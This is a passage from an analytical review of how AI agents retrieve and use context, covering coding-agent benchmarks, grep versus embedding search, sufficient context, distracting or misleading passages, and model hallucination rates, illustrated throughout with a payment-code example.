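### Relevance before there is a solution

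The March thread is the most important document in the archive if the model plans to delete the check, but it is irrelevant if the model only renames some variables. The manager's request fits either plan, so even a perfect reranker could not score the thread correctly from the request alone. The model should read the relevant documents before it decides what to change, but which documents are relevant depends on that decision.

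In programming, it is often hard to tell from the task description which files are relevant. *Agent Retrieval Bench* (2026) notes that the file an agent should inspect may be a test or the source of a fault in another part of the project, and need not resemble the task description. Outside programming, a document about a person may look useless until another document reveals that the task is about her.

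Someone searching also has to suspect that something exists before they can look for it. The query about failed charges brings up the thread immediately, but only someone already wondering about the bank would write it.

Researchers ran into versions of both difficulties long before language models. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969), John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes tried to describe actions in formal logic so that a computer could plan by deduction. They had to state what each action leaves unchanged. To prove that one person could phone another, they had to add that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. With 100 actions and 1,000 facts, a programmer might need 100,000 such statements. McCarthy and Hayes called this the *frame problem*.

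Logicians have since found compact ways to state that facts persist unless an action changes them. A related problem, listing every condition an action depends on, has been harder to solve. McCarthy pointed out that a rowing boat will get someone across a river only if the oars are present and unbroken and fit the rowlocks, and that people can always think of further conditions. Similarly, the payment program can safely retry a failed charge only if the bank's reports of failure are true, which nobody had thought to doubt until that March.

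Philosophers broadened the frame problem into the question of how a thinker can tell which of her beliefs bear on a decision without going through them all. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), Jerry Fodor argued that nobody can mark off the relevant beliefs in advance. His model was science, where evidence for a theory can come from any field. A fact about plants might bear on a question about stars if someone saw the connection. He called this *isotropy* and thought that ordinary reasoning shares it. He also argued that how well a belief is supported depends on the whole system of beliefs around it, for instance on which system is simplest overall, so looking at a few neighbouring beliefs is not enough.

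If Fodor is right, any rule that limits a search to one folder, one topic or the *k* nearest vectors will sometimes exclude the decisive fact. His argument doesn't show how often this happens. A fact about botany could matter to the shop's payment code, but an engineer who ignores botany will almost never miss anything they need.

People do not solve the general problem either. They look at what is nearby, familiar or recent, and they miss things. The newcomer in the payment example may well delete the check. A search system only has to do as well as these shortcuts to be as useful as a person, and it doesn't have to settle what is relevant before it starts. An agent could look up the change that added the duplicate check, see which engineer wrote it and when, then search her messages from that week and find the thread. It could do this without suspecting the bank, as long as it routinely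 asked why odd-looking code exists before removing it.

### Does searching in steps work?

NVIDIA's results test this reply most directly, because they compare the same embedding model with and without an agent. On BRIGHT, the embedding model alone scored 38.3. When Claude Opus 4.5 could write its own queries, read the results and search again, the score rose to 50.8. The agent made about 12 searches per question, rephrasing its queries and splitting complicated questions into simpler ones. Some of the gain may come from how well Claude ranked the final results, which would help even after a single search.

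The improvement required 148 seconds per question instead of 0.11, and the model read roughly 900,000 tokens on average. It also depended on the quality of both the language model and the embedding model. With the weaker language model gpt-oss-120b as the agent, the score was 41.3. With a poor embedding model as well, the score fell to 33.9, below that of the good embedding model without an agent.

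An agent can repeat keyword searches just as easily, and several studies from 2026 compare the two tools. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (not the NVIDIA article of the same title), Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 either an embedding index or ordinary commands such as `grep`. The questions came from BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard questions that an agent must answer from about 100,000 documents. *A New Role for Relevance* (2026) used 100 of the same questions and also tried combining the tools. The table adds two studies of other material. In every row, the agent could search as often as it liked within a budget.

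| Study | Material and model | Embedding search | `grep`-style search | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | BrowseComp-Plus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 80.0% | not tested |
| *A New Role for Relevance* | BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5.4 mini | 55% | 78% | 84% |
| Sen and colleagues | Long chat histories, GPT-5.4 in Codex | 75.9% | 93.1% | not tested |
| Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues | Questions about code, four models | 65.2% | 46.2% | not tested |

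In Li and colleagues' test, `grep` answered 176 questions that the embedding agent got wrong. The embedding agent had found at least one of the needed documents for 142 of these questions, and all of them for 59, so the advantage of `grep` did not come mainly from finding more documents. With a smaller model, GPT-5.4 nano, the agent using commands found 28% of the needed documents and the embedding agent found 57%, yet the agent using commands answered 73% of a sample of questions correctly, compared with 45% for the embedding agent. Once it had a useful document, it could search inside it for a name or a date and use that to find the next clue. This supports the claim that what is relevant can become clear during a search.

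Agents that search with commands such as `grep` do worse as the collection grows. When Li and colleagues doubled a collection to 200,000 documents by adding irrelevant ones, accuracy fell by 13.6 points and the number of commands per question more than doubled. At 400,000 documents, accuracy was 37.5%, and 20 of the 100 runs used all the commands they were allowed. `grep` doesn't rank documents by how promising they are, so the agent may never reach its first useful clue.

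*A New Role for Relevance* reduces this problem by combining embeddings with `grep`. An embedding model ranks the documents, `grep` searches them in that order, and the embedding model then ranks the matching lines so that the best ones reach the agent. This took about 24 tool calls per question, compared with 99 for `grep` alone and 68 for embeddings alone. With a million documents, the combination still answered 79% of the questions. Cursor also reports that its agent answers questions about code 12.5% more accurately with both tools than with `grep` alone, though this is the company's figure for its own product.

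The result for code is probably reversed partly because the experiment compared delegation as well as search tools. Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues asked 720 questions about 15 open-source projects. Their `grep` system had a planning agent that passed the searching to a second copy of the model, while the embedding system used a single agent. In the `grep` system, 41.8% of the failures arose in the hand-off between the two copies, usually with no sign of it in the final answer. One model, Gemini 3 Flash, also accounts for much of the difference. It did 50 points better with embeddings, while the other three models did about nine points better on average.

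Sen and colleagues found that the software around the model can matter as much as the search method. When results went straight into the context, `grep` beat embeddings in all ten combinations of model and software. When the software saved the results to a file that the agent had to open, embeddings won in five of the ten, and GPT-5.4's score with `grep` fell from 93.1% to 55.2%. The researchers had also extracted dates and events from the chat histories into tidy records beforehand, which suited `grep`. *GrepSeek* (2026) trained an agent to search with `grep`. The agent had the best results on five of eight question-answering benchmarks, but embeddings were better suited to questions worded differently from the documents.

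Searching in steps answers part of Fodor's worry. Agents find documents whose relevance nobody could have seen from the question, and they do so best when they can search in more than one way. But all these experiments start from an explicit question, which implies that an answer exists, and the agent can check whether it has found one. An instruction like "Simplify the payment code" doesn't indicate that anything needs to be found, so an agent can delete the check, pass the tests and stop. To test that case, researchers would have to hide a decisive document in a project's archive, ask for a change that makes it matter without hinting that it exists, and count how often the agent searches the archive.

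## How well do coding agents find the context they need?

An agent fixing a bug has more to go on than one told to simplify the payment code, because a bug report describes a symptom whose cause is usually somewhere in the project. But the report rarely names the right files, and test results alone don't show whether the agent read them. *ContextBench* (2026) therefore scores the agent's search separately from its fix.

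### Marking the code that a fix requires

The benchmark has 1,136 issues from 66 repositories in eight programming languages. Its developers took the issues from four older benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, and favoured those that few agents had solved or whose fixes touched several distant files. For each issue, an annotator started from the *patch*, the set of changes that resolved it, and traced the functions, classes and data it relied on. The annotator marked the smallest amount of code that seemed sufficient, which took about 40 minutes on average.

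GPT-5 then tried to fix the issue using only the marked code. If at least one of five attempts passed the project's tests, the marked code counted as sufficient, and a second annotator removed any redundant code. If all five failed, two more annotators each tried marking the code again, and the three agreed on a final version. The marked code averages about four files and 460 lines per issue.

During a run, software logs the code that the agent opens. Before submitting its patch, the agent must also list the files and line numbers it used. The main scores compare the lines on this list, *A*, with the lines the annotators marked, *G*:

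recall = |*A* ∩ *G*| / |*G*|

precision = |*A* ∩ *G*| / |*A*|

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here |*G*| is the number of lines in *G*, and *A* ∩ *G* is the set of lines in both *A* and *G*. F1 combines precision and recall, and is low if either is low. For example, a recall of 100% and a precision of 1% give an F1 of about 0.02.

One of the agents tested had a line recall of 61% and a precision of 30%. If an issue needs 100 lines, an agent with these scores lists about 61 of them, along with about 140 that aren't needed. This is only an illustration. ContextBench's *Metrics* explains that the published scores are averages that count every task equally, whatever its size. The agent may also have read some of the 39 missing lines but left them off its list.

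### Simple and elaborate agents

The table compares five agents that all used GPT-5, on a subset of 500 issues.

| Agent | How it searches | File recall | Line recall | Line precision | Line F1 | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | Ordinary shell commands | 68.2% | 60.6% | 30.1% | 0.312 | 47.2% |
| Agentless | Embedding search in fixed stages | 60.9% | 46.1% | 31.8% | 0.376 | 45.2% |
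| SWE-agent | Special tools for browsing files | 72.6% | 47.6% | 22.8% | 0.208 | 49.0% |
| OpenHands | Special tools for browsing files | 73.3% | 47.2% | 20.3% | 0.130 | 49.0% |
| Prometheus | A map of links within the repository | 71.7% | 58.4% | 19.5% | 0.231 | 51.2% |

The simplest agent, mini-SWE-agent, had the highest line recall and almost the highest precision. The more elaborate agents improved file recall by a few points at most, and the best of them solved only four percentage points more of the issues.

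Agentless's line F1, the highest of the five, is probably not comparable with the others. It exactly equals the F1 calculated from the agent's average recall and average precision. The other four scores are averages of each task's F1, which are lower because many tasks have high recall and low precision, or the reverse. Mini-SWE-agent's F1 would be 0.40 if it were calculated the way Agentless's seems to have been.

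One of OpenHands' failures shows how a search can go wrong early. The issue concerned time zones in Django, a web framework that works with several kinds of database. The agent searched for a function name that occurs only in the MySQL code. It had seen the folders for SQLite and Oracle in a directory listing and had reproduced the fault in SQLite, but then fixed only the MySQL code.

Early results may steer agents in general. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studied 499 runs in which an agent had to find the files relevant to an issue. The file paths that had just appeared in the agent's tool results were the best predictor of its next action, and the links between files in the code were a weaker one.

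### Code that agents read and then leave out

*ContextBench* also compares four models using mini-SWE-agent. The fourth column gives the share of the necessary code that a model opened during the run but left off its final list.

| Model | Line recall | Line precision | Read but not listed | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.8% | 37.4% | 19.6% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5 | 60.6% | 30.1% | 17.9% | 47.2% |
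| Devstral 2 | 40.4% | 48.5% | 43.5% | 40.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.3% | 52.9% | 43.1% | 36.4% |

The paper concludes that models favour recall over precision, but at the level of lines, only the top two models had higher recall than precision. Devstral 2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had higher precision. At the level of whole files, only Claude Sonnet 4.5 had higher recall than precision.

The differences in recall come partly from what the models chose to list. If the fourth column refers to lines, Devstral 2 opened roughly 72% of the necessary lines, about as many as GPT-5 (74%) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (73%), so it had found the code but didn't list it. Gemini 2.5 Pro opened about 55%.

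The paper treats this gap as evidence that agents often find the right code and then fail to use it in the patch. That may be true, but the list is the agent's own account of what it used. The agent could leave out a function it relied on, or include one that had no influence on the patch.

GPT-5 took about six reading steps per issue and opened 119 lines at a time, while Devstral 2 took 22 steps of 12 lines each and cost twice as much. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found necessary code earlier in its runs than the other models did, but on average it had already seen 71% of the code it opened at each step.

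### Do better searches lead to better fixes?

Among the five agents, the share of issues solved rises with file recall (a correlation of 0.86), is only weakly related to line recall (0.34), and falls as line precision rises (−0.93). But five agents are too few to establish a pattern, and their success rates differ by only six points, with a margin of error of about four points on each. SWE-agent and OpenHands solved the same share of issues with quite different F1 scores. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) similarly found, in 143,209 runs, that agents with nearly equal success could work in consistently different ways.

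Among the four models, line recall and success have a correlation of 0.93. This could mean that finding more of the code leads to better fixes, or just that stronger models are better at both searching and programming.

*Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines where failed attempts go wrong by comparing agents' runs with the patches the projects accepted. It sorts each failure by the first stage at which the agent reached fewer than half of the files or functions that the accepted patch changed. The table gives the results for GPT-5 in SWE-agent. PolyBench Verified is a set of 382 issues in Python, Java, JavaScript and TypeScript.

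| Where GPT-5 failed | SWE-bench Verified | PolyBench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Did not open the right files | 6.7% | 18.8% |
| Opened the files but missed the right functions | 4.3% | 41.3% |
| Saw the functions but edited other code | 20.9% | 8.7% |
| Edited the right functions incorrectly | 68.1% | 31.2% |

Problems with finding and reading code account for 11% of the failures on SWE-bench Verified and 60% on PolyBench Verified. Kim and colleagues stress the first result and conclude that progress for capable models depends on the quality of their patches. The PolyBench result suggests that this does not hold for every kind of project. SWE-bench Verified covers only 12 well-known Python projects, which models may know from training.

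This method counts only the functions that the accepted patch changed, but an agent can edit the right function and still lack context. In a case from *ContextBench*, the agent Prometheus was fixing how a Python library merges its settings. It read two methods of a class but not the one that creates new objects of that class. It then passed the class an unsupported type of input, and 26 tests failed.

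Agents also have trouble recognising the right code when they open it. Kim and colleagues showed GPT-5 a message confirming that a file was relevant whenever it opened one that the accepted patch changed. This raised its success rate by 4.6 percentage points, though the agent had already found the file. Because this hint requires knowing the answer, they also tried confirming files that at least three of six other models had opened. GPT-5 then solved 69% of the issues instead of 66%, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.08). About half of the confirmed files were not in the accepted patch.

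### Judging a search by the known solution

The annotators who marked the necessary code knew the solution, but an agent has to search without it. An engineer looking for a fault reads code to rule it out, which may be useful even if that code has no place in the final explanation. Kim and colleagues found that agents opened 8 to 12 times as many files as the accepted patch changed. Some of that reading is waste, but a precision score cannot distinguish it from sensible checks.

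Another valid solution may depend on different code. *ContextBench* tested this on 82 issues with more than one working patch, tracing the necessary code from each patch. The overlap, measured as the code in both sets divided by the code in either, averaged 0.95. However, the paper had selected patches that do the same thing but are written differently, so a high overlap was likely.

Kim and colleagues provide better evidence from patches that different models wrote. In 93.7% of 350 issues that at least two models solved, the successful patches changed exactly the same functions. These are the easier issues, though, and two programmers can change the same function after reading different code.

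*SWE-Explore* covers 848 issues from 203 repositories. It determines which lines are necessary for a fix from what several successful agents consulted, rather than from a single patch. Modern systems were good at finding the right files but less good at covering the right lines, and benchmark scores correlated closely with success at repairs. The method still relies on hindsight, and it leaves out anything that agents tend to overlook while still passing the tests.

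The duplicate check in the payment program could be such a case. A good simplification leaves the check alone, so an annotator who starts from the changed lines might never mark it. The annotators marked only code, so they would also have left out the thread about the March incident. *CORE-Bench* (2026) is broader, with 2,580 searches for supporting code, documentation and tests. Its labels come from an automated process, since developers rarely record which context they used.

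### Tests, causes and side effects

*Agent Retrieval Bench* sets several kinds of search that come up in a programmer's work. It has 427 samples from 25 repositories, each frozen as it was before the change in question. In 345 of them, a search system has to rank the repository's files so that the necessary ones come near the top. The measure in the table is the *mean reciprocal rank*:

MRR = (1/*N*) × Σ 1/*r*ᵢ

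where *r*ᵢ is the rank of the first necessary file in sample *i*, and *N* is the number of samples. If that file always came third, the score would be 0.33.

| Task | The search starts from | Files to find | Samples | Best MRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `code2test` | A description of a change | Related tests | 106 | 0.32 (Qwen3-4B) |
| `comment2context` | A reviewer's comment and the file it concerns | Other files needed to act on it | 80 | 0.30 (Jina-0.5B) |
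| `trace2code` | Error output from a failed test | Files containing the cause | 101 | 0.27 (RepoMap) |
| `edit2ripple` | One edit and the purpose of the change | Other files it affects | 58 | 0.29 (pplx-4B) |

RepoMap ranks files by their names and the references between them, and the other three winners are embedding models. No method was best at everything. Qwen3-4B had the best overall MRR, but its MRR was only 0.08 when the query was error output, which tends to include the name of the failed test but not of the faulty file. RepoMap can follow the references from the test to the file.

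Across all four tasks, the share of necessary files that appeared in the top 20 results ranged from 45% for BM25 to 70% for Qwen3-8B. The 70% figure depends heavily on a few projects, since one repository supplies a quarter of these samples. It drops to 62% when every repository is weighted equally. After finding a necessary file, an agent still has to find the relevant passage in it. The typical necessary file has 515 lines, and where annotators marked the relevant passage, it was typically 27 lines long.

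Agents tried the first three tasks, which have 287 samples in total. OpenAI's coding agent Codex opened none of the necessary files in 27% of the samples with GPT-5.4 and 29% with GPT-5.5. An agent using the smaller GPT-5.4 mini missed them all in 35%. Codex, which searches in steps, and Qwen3-8B, which ranks the files once, missed different files. In 17% of the samples, Qwen3-8B had a necessary file in its top 20 that Codex with GPT-5.4 never opened, while in 10% only the agent found one.

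In a smaller experiment, Codex with GPT-5.5 started with some files and could then search for more. It could make up to 16 tool calls and submit up to three files. The experiment used 45 samples, with one run per condition.

| Files given at the start | Found a necessary file | F1 of the files submitted | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 0.32 | 3.7 |
| Random unnecessary files | 73% | 0.34 | 8.5 |
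| Results of a combined search | 80% | 0.40 | 5.4 |
| The necessary files | 100% | 0.63 | 4.2 |

Starting with even unhelpful files raised the share of successful searches, apparently because the agent then searched more than twice as much. Without them, it usually stopped after using less than a quarter of its allowed calls. Even when it started with the necessary files, it often submitted other files or left out some of the necessary ones. The agent did not write a patch in this experiment, so the results don't measure how much starting with better files would improve the fix.

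None of these experiments includes the strongest current models. ContextBench's leaderboard lists only the four models from 2025, and the newest model in *Agent Retrieval Bench* is GPT-5.5. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 may well search better, but the small difference between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 gives little indication of whether they do.

The fourth task, finding the other files that a change affects, is closest to the engineer's warning to the colleague planning a refund feature. In one sample, a developer is changing `clap`, a library for command-line programs, so that an option can have several default values. Starting from an edit to the file that interprets commands, the search has to find the file where programmers declare options and the tests for default values.

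The best method, Qwen3-4B, placed 71% of the affected files in its top 20. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, no method could include more than 51% of them, even counting files shown only in part. Agents did not attempt this task. The task counts a file as affected only if the developers changed it at the time and evidence such as a shared name connects it to the edit. It would miss an affected file that everyone forgot, or a refund feature whose only link to the payment code is a fact about the bank.

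### When there is nothing to find

In the remaining 82 samples, the right response is to return no files. In 32, the benchmark's developers paired a problem with the wrong repository. The other 50 are real reports of problems that, according to the maintainers, originated outside the project. For example, one user of the testing tool pytest reported a crash on Windows, but the fault was in Python itself.

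*Agent Retrieval Bench* tested a simple rule for these cases: return nothing if the best match scores below a threshold. It set the threshold on some repositories and tested it on others. A keyword method rejected all 32 mismatched repositories but only 34% of the real reports. The pytest report uses pytest's vocabulary, so it matches pytest's files well.

Stricter thresholds lowered the overall success rate. When the developers set them using only the real reports and the ordinary searches, the embedding model Jina-0.5B correctly returned nothing for 94% of the reports, but it also returned nothing for 62% of the searches that had an answer. Its overall success rate fell from 49% without the rule to 33% with it, and the rates of the two keyword methods fell even more.

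A language model could use evidence that these scores don't account for. The user who reported the crash had already found a similar report for Python and wondered whether pytest was the cause. An agent that read this could check the other report before searching pytest's code, but the benchmark did not test agents on these cases.

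## What happens to a model's reasoning when its context is incomplete, irrelevant or wrong?

In the payment example, a model may not receive the thread about the March incident, or may receive it along with 199 threads unrelated to the duplicate check. It may also read the shop's automated tests, whose simulated bank never misreports a charge, and conclude that the real bank is just as reliable. Fixing one of these problems can make another worse, since a wider search brings in missing facts but also more irrelevant and false text.

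### Text that does not contain the answer

Developers of search systems usually measure whether retrieved text is relevant to the question. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked whether it is enough to answer the question. Two of the researchers, Rashtchian and Juan (2025), illustrate the difference in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* by asking which famous laboratory had the room whose number supposedly gave the web's "Page Not Found" error its code, 404. A passage about the causes of 404 errors is highly relevant but insufficient, while one that places the room at CERN, the European physics laboratory, is sufficient. The story about the room is a myth, but the definition doesn't require the text to be true.

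More exactly, a context is sufficient for a question if some answer is plausible given the information in that context. A reader may combine facts from the text but not invent a connection between them. For example, a text that says only that Bob's mother was born in New York is insufficient for the question "Where was Bob born?" It becomes sufficient if it also says that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York.

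Human experts used this definition to label 115 pairs of questions and contexts. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the definition and one worked example, matched 93% of their labels. The table shows how five models from 2024 responded to the 52 questions with insufficient context. For comparison, the last column gives their wrong answers on the other 63.

| Model | Correct | Declined to answer | Wrong | Wrong with sufficient context |
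|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% | 12.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% | 17.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% | 25.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% | 14.3% |

All five models declined at least half of these questions. But when they answered, every model except GPT-4o was wrong more than 70% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost never gave a wrong answer when the context was sufficient, so most of its errors came from answering when it should have declined.

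Declining whenever the context is insufficient would also be a poor rule. On larger sets of standard questions, the leading models correctly answered 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient context. Some were yes-or-no questions, which a guess will often get right. In other cases, the text supplied one fact the model lacked, and the model had learned the rest in training. Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence estimate to decide when it should answer. This raised the share of the model's answers that were correct by up to about 10%.

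Models also answer more often when they are given documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them. Part of that change is desirable, because many of the documents contained the answer. Rashtchian and Juan report a more worrying change in Gemma, which answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context. The first figure seems to cover all the questions and the second only those with insufficient context. Those questions may be harder, so the comparison probably overstates the harm.

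Training a model to say "I don't know" can make it give more wrong answers. Joren and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on 2,000 questions, after replacing the answers to 400 of the questions that had insufficient context with "I don't know". On questions that require combining several facts, the model declined to answer 11.8% of the time before the training and only 2.2% afterwards, while its wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%. After the same training without any "I don't know" examples, it never declined, so the other 1,600 examples had probably taught it to answer every question.

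Checking whether context is sufficient works best when the question makes the gap obvious, as when the answer is a name that the text does not contain. In the payment program, the code and the tests make it plausible that the duplicate check is redundant, so even a careful reader could rate that context as sufficient and delete the check.

### Irrelevant sentences and misleading passages

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, added an irrelevant sentence to school arithmetic problems. In one problem, Maria buys bars of soap that each cost $8 and last two months, and the question is how much she will spend on soap in a year. The correct answer is $48. The added sentence said that Maria's neighbour buys shampoo and moisturiser every ten months. With one prompting method, OpenAI's model Codex used the neighbour's ten months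 in its calculation for Maria and answered $960.

Codex solved 95% of the 100 original problems when it reasoned step by step, but only 72.4% of the versions with an added sentence. It solved every version of only 6% of the problems, and the best single-attempt method without special instructions reached 18%. This second measure is strict, because one error across a problem's roughly 40 versions counted as failure. The researchers also chose problems that at least one of their methods could solve, so even harmless changes might have lowered the scores a little.

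The model scored 63.1% with sentences on the same topic as the problem and 80.7% with unrelated ones. Telling the model to feel free to ignore irrelevant information raised its overall score to 77.8%. Taking the most common answer from 20 attempts raised it to 88.1%.

These models are long out of date, but later ones still have the same weakness. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, generated arithmetic problems from graphs of quantities so they could control which facts were irrelevant. The irrelevant facts led models to choose the wrong steps and made their arithmetic less accurate. Training with strong distractors helped, even on problems unlike those in the training set.

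*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) evaluated reasoning models on 11 existing tests to which the researchers added a random document, a random chat history or a misleading passage that another model had written to resemble the question. They removed passages that would have helped. The table gives Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six of the tests and its simple averages across all 11.

| Test | Nothing added | Random document | Random chat | Misleading passage |
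|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining facts from several documents (MultihopRAG) | 84.0 | 81.0 | 82.8 | 33.0 |
| Fact-seeking questions (SealQA) | 65.6 | 65.1 | 64.8 | 64.0 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 84.4 | 72.0 | 72.0 | 69.8 |
| Mixed reasoning problems (BBEH-Mini) | 70.2 | 66.3 | 58.5 | 35.2 |
| Customer service with tools (TauBench Retail) | 74.8 | 70.4 | 40.0 | 25.2 |
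| Average of all 11 | 80.2 | 74.2 | 67.3 | 57.0 |

Lee and colleagues report drops of 38.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 80.6% for a small DeepSeek model. They use the harmonic mean, which makes the drops larger because it gives the most weight to the lowest scores. With plain averages, the drops are 29% and 45%, which is still a lot for text that a person could skip. However, some of the misleading passages may suggest a wrong answer, in which case the test also measures whether a model relies on false statements.

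Lee and colleagues also gave the models a search tool, a calculator and the ability to plan in several steps. These agents did better than the plain models on clean input but worse in all three noisy conditions. The researchers think an agent treats a distracting passage as evidence, draws a tentative conclusion from it, and relies on that conclusion in its next step. It may also run searches based on the mistake, which add more irrelevant text.

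Training can recover some of the loss, but it is unclear how. With misleading passages, the small model Qwen3-4B had a harmonic mean score of 24.6 before training and 31.5 after training that rewarded correct answers. Also rewarding the model for identifying the useful information in its reasoning raised the score to 33.4, so most of the gain came from the ordinary reward, which Lee and colleagues describe as inadequate. That reward also nearly doubled the model's score on competition mathematics, from 14.4 to 27.2. The model may have become better at reasoning in general, rather than at ignoring distractions specifically.

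### When the text contradicts training

Researchers call it a *knowledge conflict* when a model's context contradicts its pre-trained knowledge. In tests reported in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), four of five models followed the context in about 94% to 100% of cases when it was the only source and nothing prompted them to recall what they already knew. The certainty of the pre-trained knowledge made little difference.

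Models are more likely to follow a false passage when it is plausible. Crudely swapping one name for another in a passage often leaves clues that something is wrong. In an earlier study by Xie and colleagues, which the paper reviews, models followed fluent false passages 96% of the time. Other researchers found that confident wording made models more likely to follow a passage in controlled tests but had almost no relation to whether they used real documents.

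Irrelevant text can keep a model from using what it learned in training, even when the text doesn't contradict that knowledge. The same paper describes a 2024 experiment in which Cheng and colleagues put an unrelated passage before questions that models could answer from training. This is like asking who directed *The Dark Knight* after a paragraph about medieval poetry. Six models disregarded the trained answer in over 60% of cases. Random documents affected Gemini 2.5 Pro much less in Lee and colleagues' tests. Newer models may therefore be more robust, although the two experiments used different questions.

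*Task Matters* (2025) found that when a passage contradicts what a model learned in training, the effect depends on the task. If the model has to answer from the passage, it does worse because its trained knowledge interferes. If it has to answer from its own knowledge, the passage misleads it, but less plausible passages do less harm because the model relies on its training instead. Contradictions have little effect on tasks that need hardly any knowledge.

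Models don't appear to have a fixed preference between their training and the text they are given. *Task Matters* stresses how often they answer from their training, while *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* reports that they almost always follow the text. The second result, however, applies only when there is one source and nothing prompts the model to recall the answer it learned in training.

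Always favoring context over training, or the reverse, would be a mistake. A model that always favored its context would assume the real bank behaves like the simulated one in the shop's tests, while one that always favored its training might dismiss the March thread, because banks rarely report that a charge has failed when it has gone through. To choose correctly, the model has to consider why each text was written. A programmer made the simulated bank reliable to keep the tests simple, whereas the engineer's thread describes what the real bank did. Old documents are harder to judge because they may have been right when someone wrote them.

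### Does poor context make reasoning shallower?

A model's score does not show how deeply it has reasoned. The model may get a question right by recalling one fact, or get it wrong by making a mistake in the last of ten steps. *Depth* can mean the number of dependent steps the model completes correctly, or the number of possibilities it investigates before settling on an answer. There is little evidence on how context affects either, because most experiments report only whether the final answer was correct.

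Retrieval helps models answer questions that take several steps. Joren and colleagues tested Mistral 7B on MuSiQue, where each question links two to four simpler ones. It answered 6.6% of the questions correctly without documents and 28.8% with them. But the documents contained facts that the model lacked, so the improvement doesn't show that it reasoned better. Models also made some errors when the context was sufficient. GPT-4o answered 83.4% of the MuSiQue questions with sufficient context correctly, and Joren and colleagues found cases where a model had all the facts but failed to put them together.

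A better test would give the model every fact it needs in each run and vary only the number of steps needed to combine them. If retrieval only supplies facts, its benefit should disappear once the model has them all. If retrieved material such as a worked solution also improves reasoning, adding it should still help, and should help most on problems that take the most steps.

Competition mathematics requires long chains of reasoning but few facts from the context, and misleading passages lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on it by only 4.5 points. They lowered its score on questions that combine facts from documents by 51 points. This difference is indirect evidence that the passages mainly led the model to start from the wrong facts and left its ability to reason through many steps largely intact. The pattern doesn't hold for every model, though. DeepSeek-R1's mathematics score fell from 76.0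 to 41.4, and Yang and colleagues found damage to both the choice of steps and the arithmetic.

More reasoning may not correct the errors that poor context causes. Lee and colleagues report that, in noisy settings, accuracy declined as models used more reasoning tokens. They think the models keep returning to the distracting text and misinterpret it further. But a model may also write more because it is already confused or the problem is hard, so the correlation alone doesn't prove that shorter reasoning would have been better.

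It is also unclear how often models stop searching too early. Codex seemed to stop too early in *Agent Retrieval Bench*, where it left most of its allowed calls unused, but that experiment measured only whether it found files.

*Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a Google product that breaks a request into parts and keeps searching until it classifies the context as sufficient. In one example, a user asks for the specifications of the server used in "Project X". A single search might find documents about the project but miss the specifications, which may be somewhere else. The system can look them up only after it has identified which server the project uses. Repeated searching should prevent the system from stopping too early in some cases, provided it can detect that something is missing.

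### Do models admit that they do not know?

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures a simpler form of this ability with AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of difficult factual questions that models answer without being given documents. To calculate a model's "hallucination rate", the firm takes the questions the model did not answer correctly and finds the share on which it guessed instead of declining to answer.

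The rates vary widely between models. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, from October 2026, gave rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, from November, gave a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. So when leading models can't answer a question correctly, some almost always decline, while others guess at least half the time.

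A low rate does not mean that a model knows more. The firm also publishes an index that rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores questions that the model declines. If a model answers a share *a* of the questions correctly and guesses on a share *h* of the rest, its score out of 100 is

index = 100 × [*a* − *h*(1 − *a*)]

Gemini 4 Carbon scores 54 and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 48. Combined with their guessing rates, these scores imply that Carbon answers about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly, while Opus 5.5 answers more correctly (about 65%) but also more wrongly (about 17%). When the benchmark launched, the best score was only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025).

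These tests measure whether a model recognises the limits of its pre-trained knowledge. They don't show how it behaves when given a relevant but incomplete document, the situation in which the models in Joren and colleagues' study became more willing to answer.

At work, asking for missing information is often more useful than declining. A newcomer to the payment program who can't tell why the check exists asks whoever wrote it. Joren and colleagues included asking for more information in their description of ideal behaviour, but they scored each response only as correct, wrong or declined, so a model that asked the right question would have received no credit for it.

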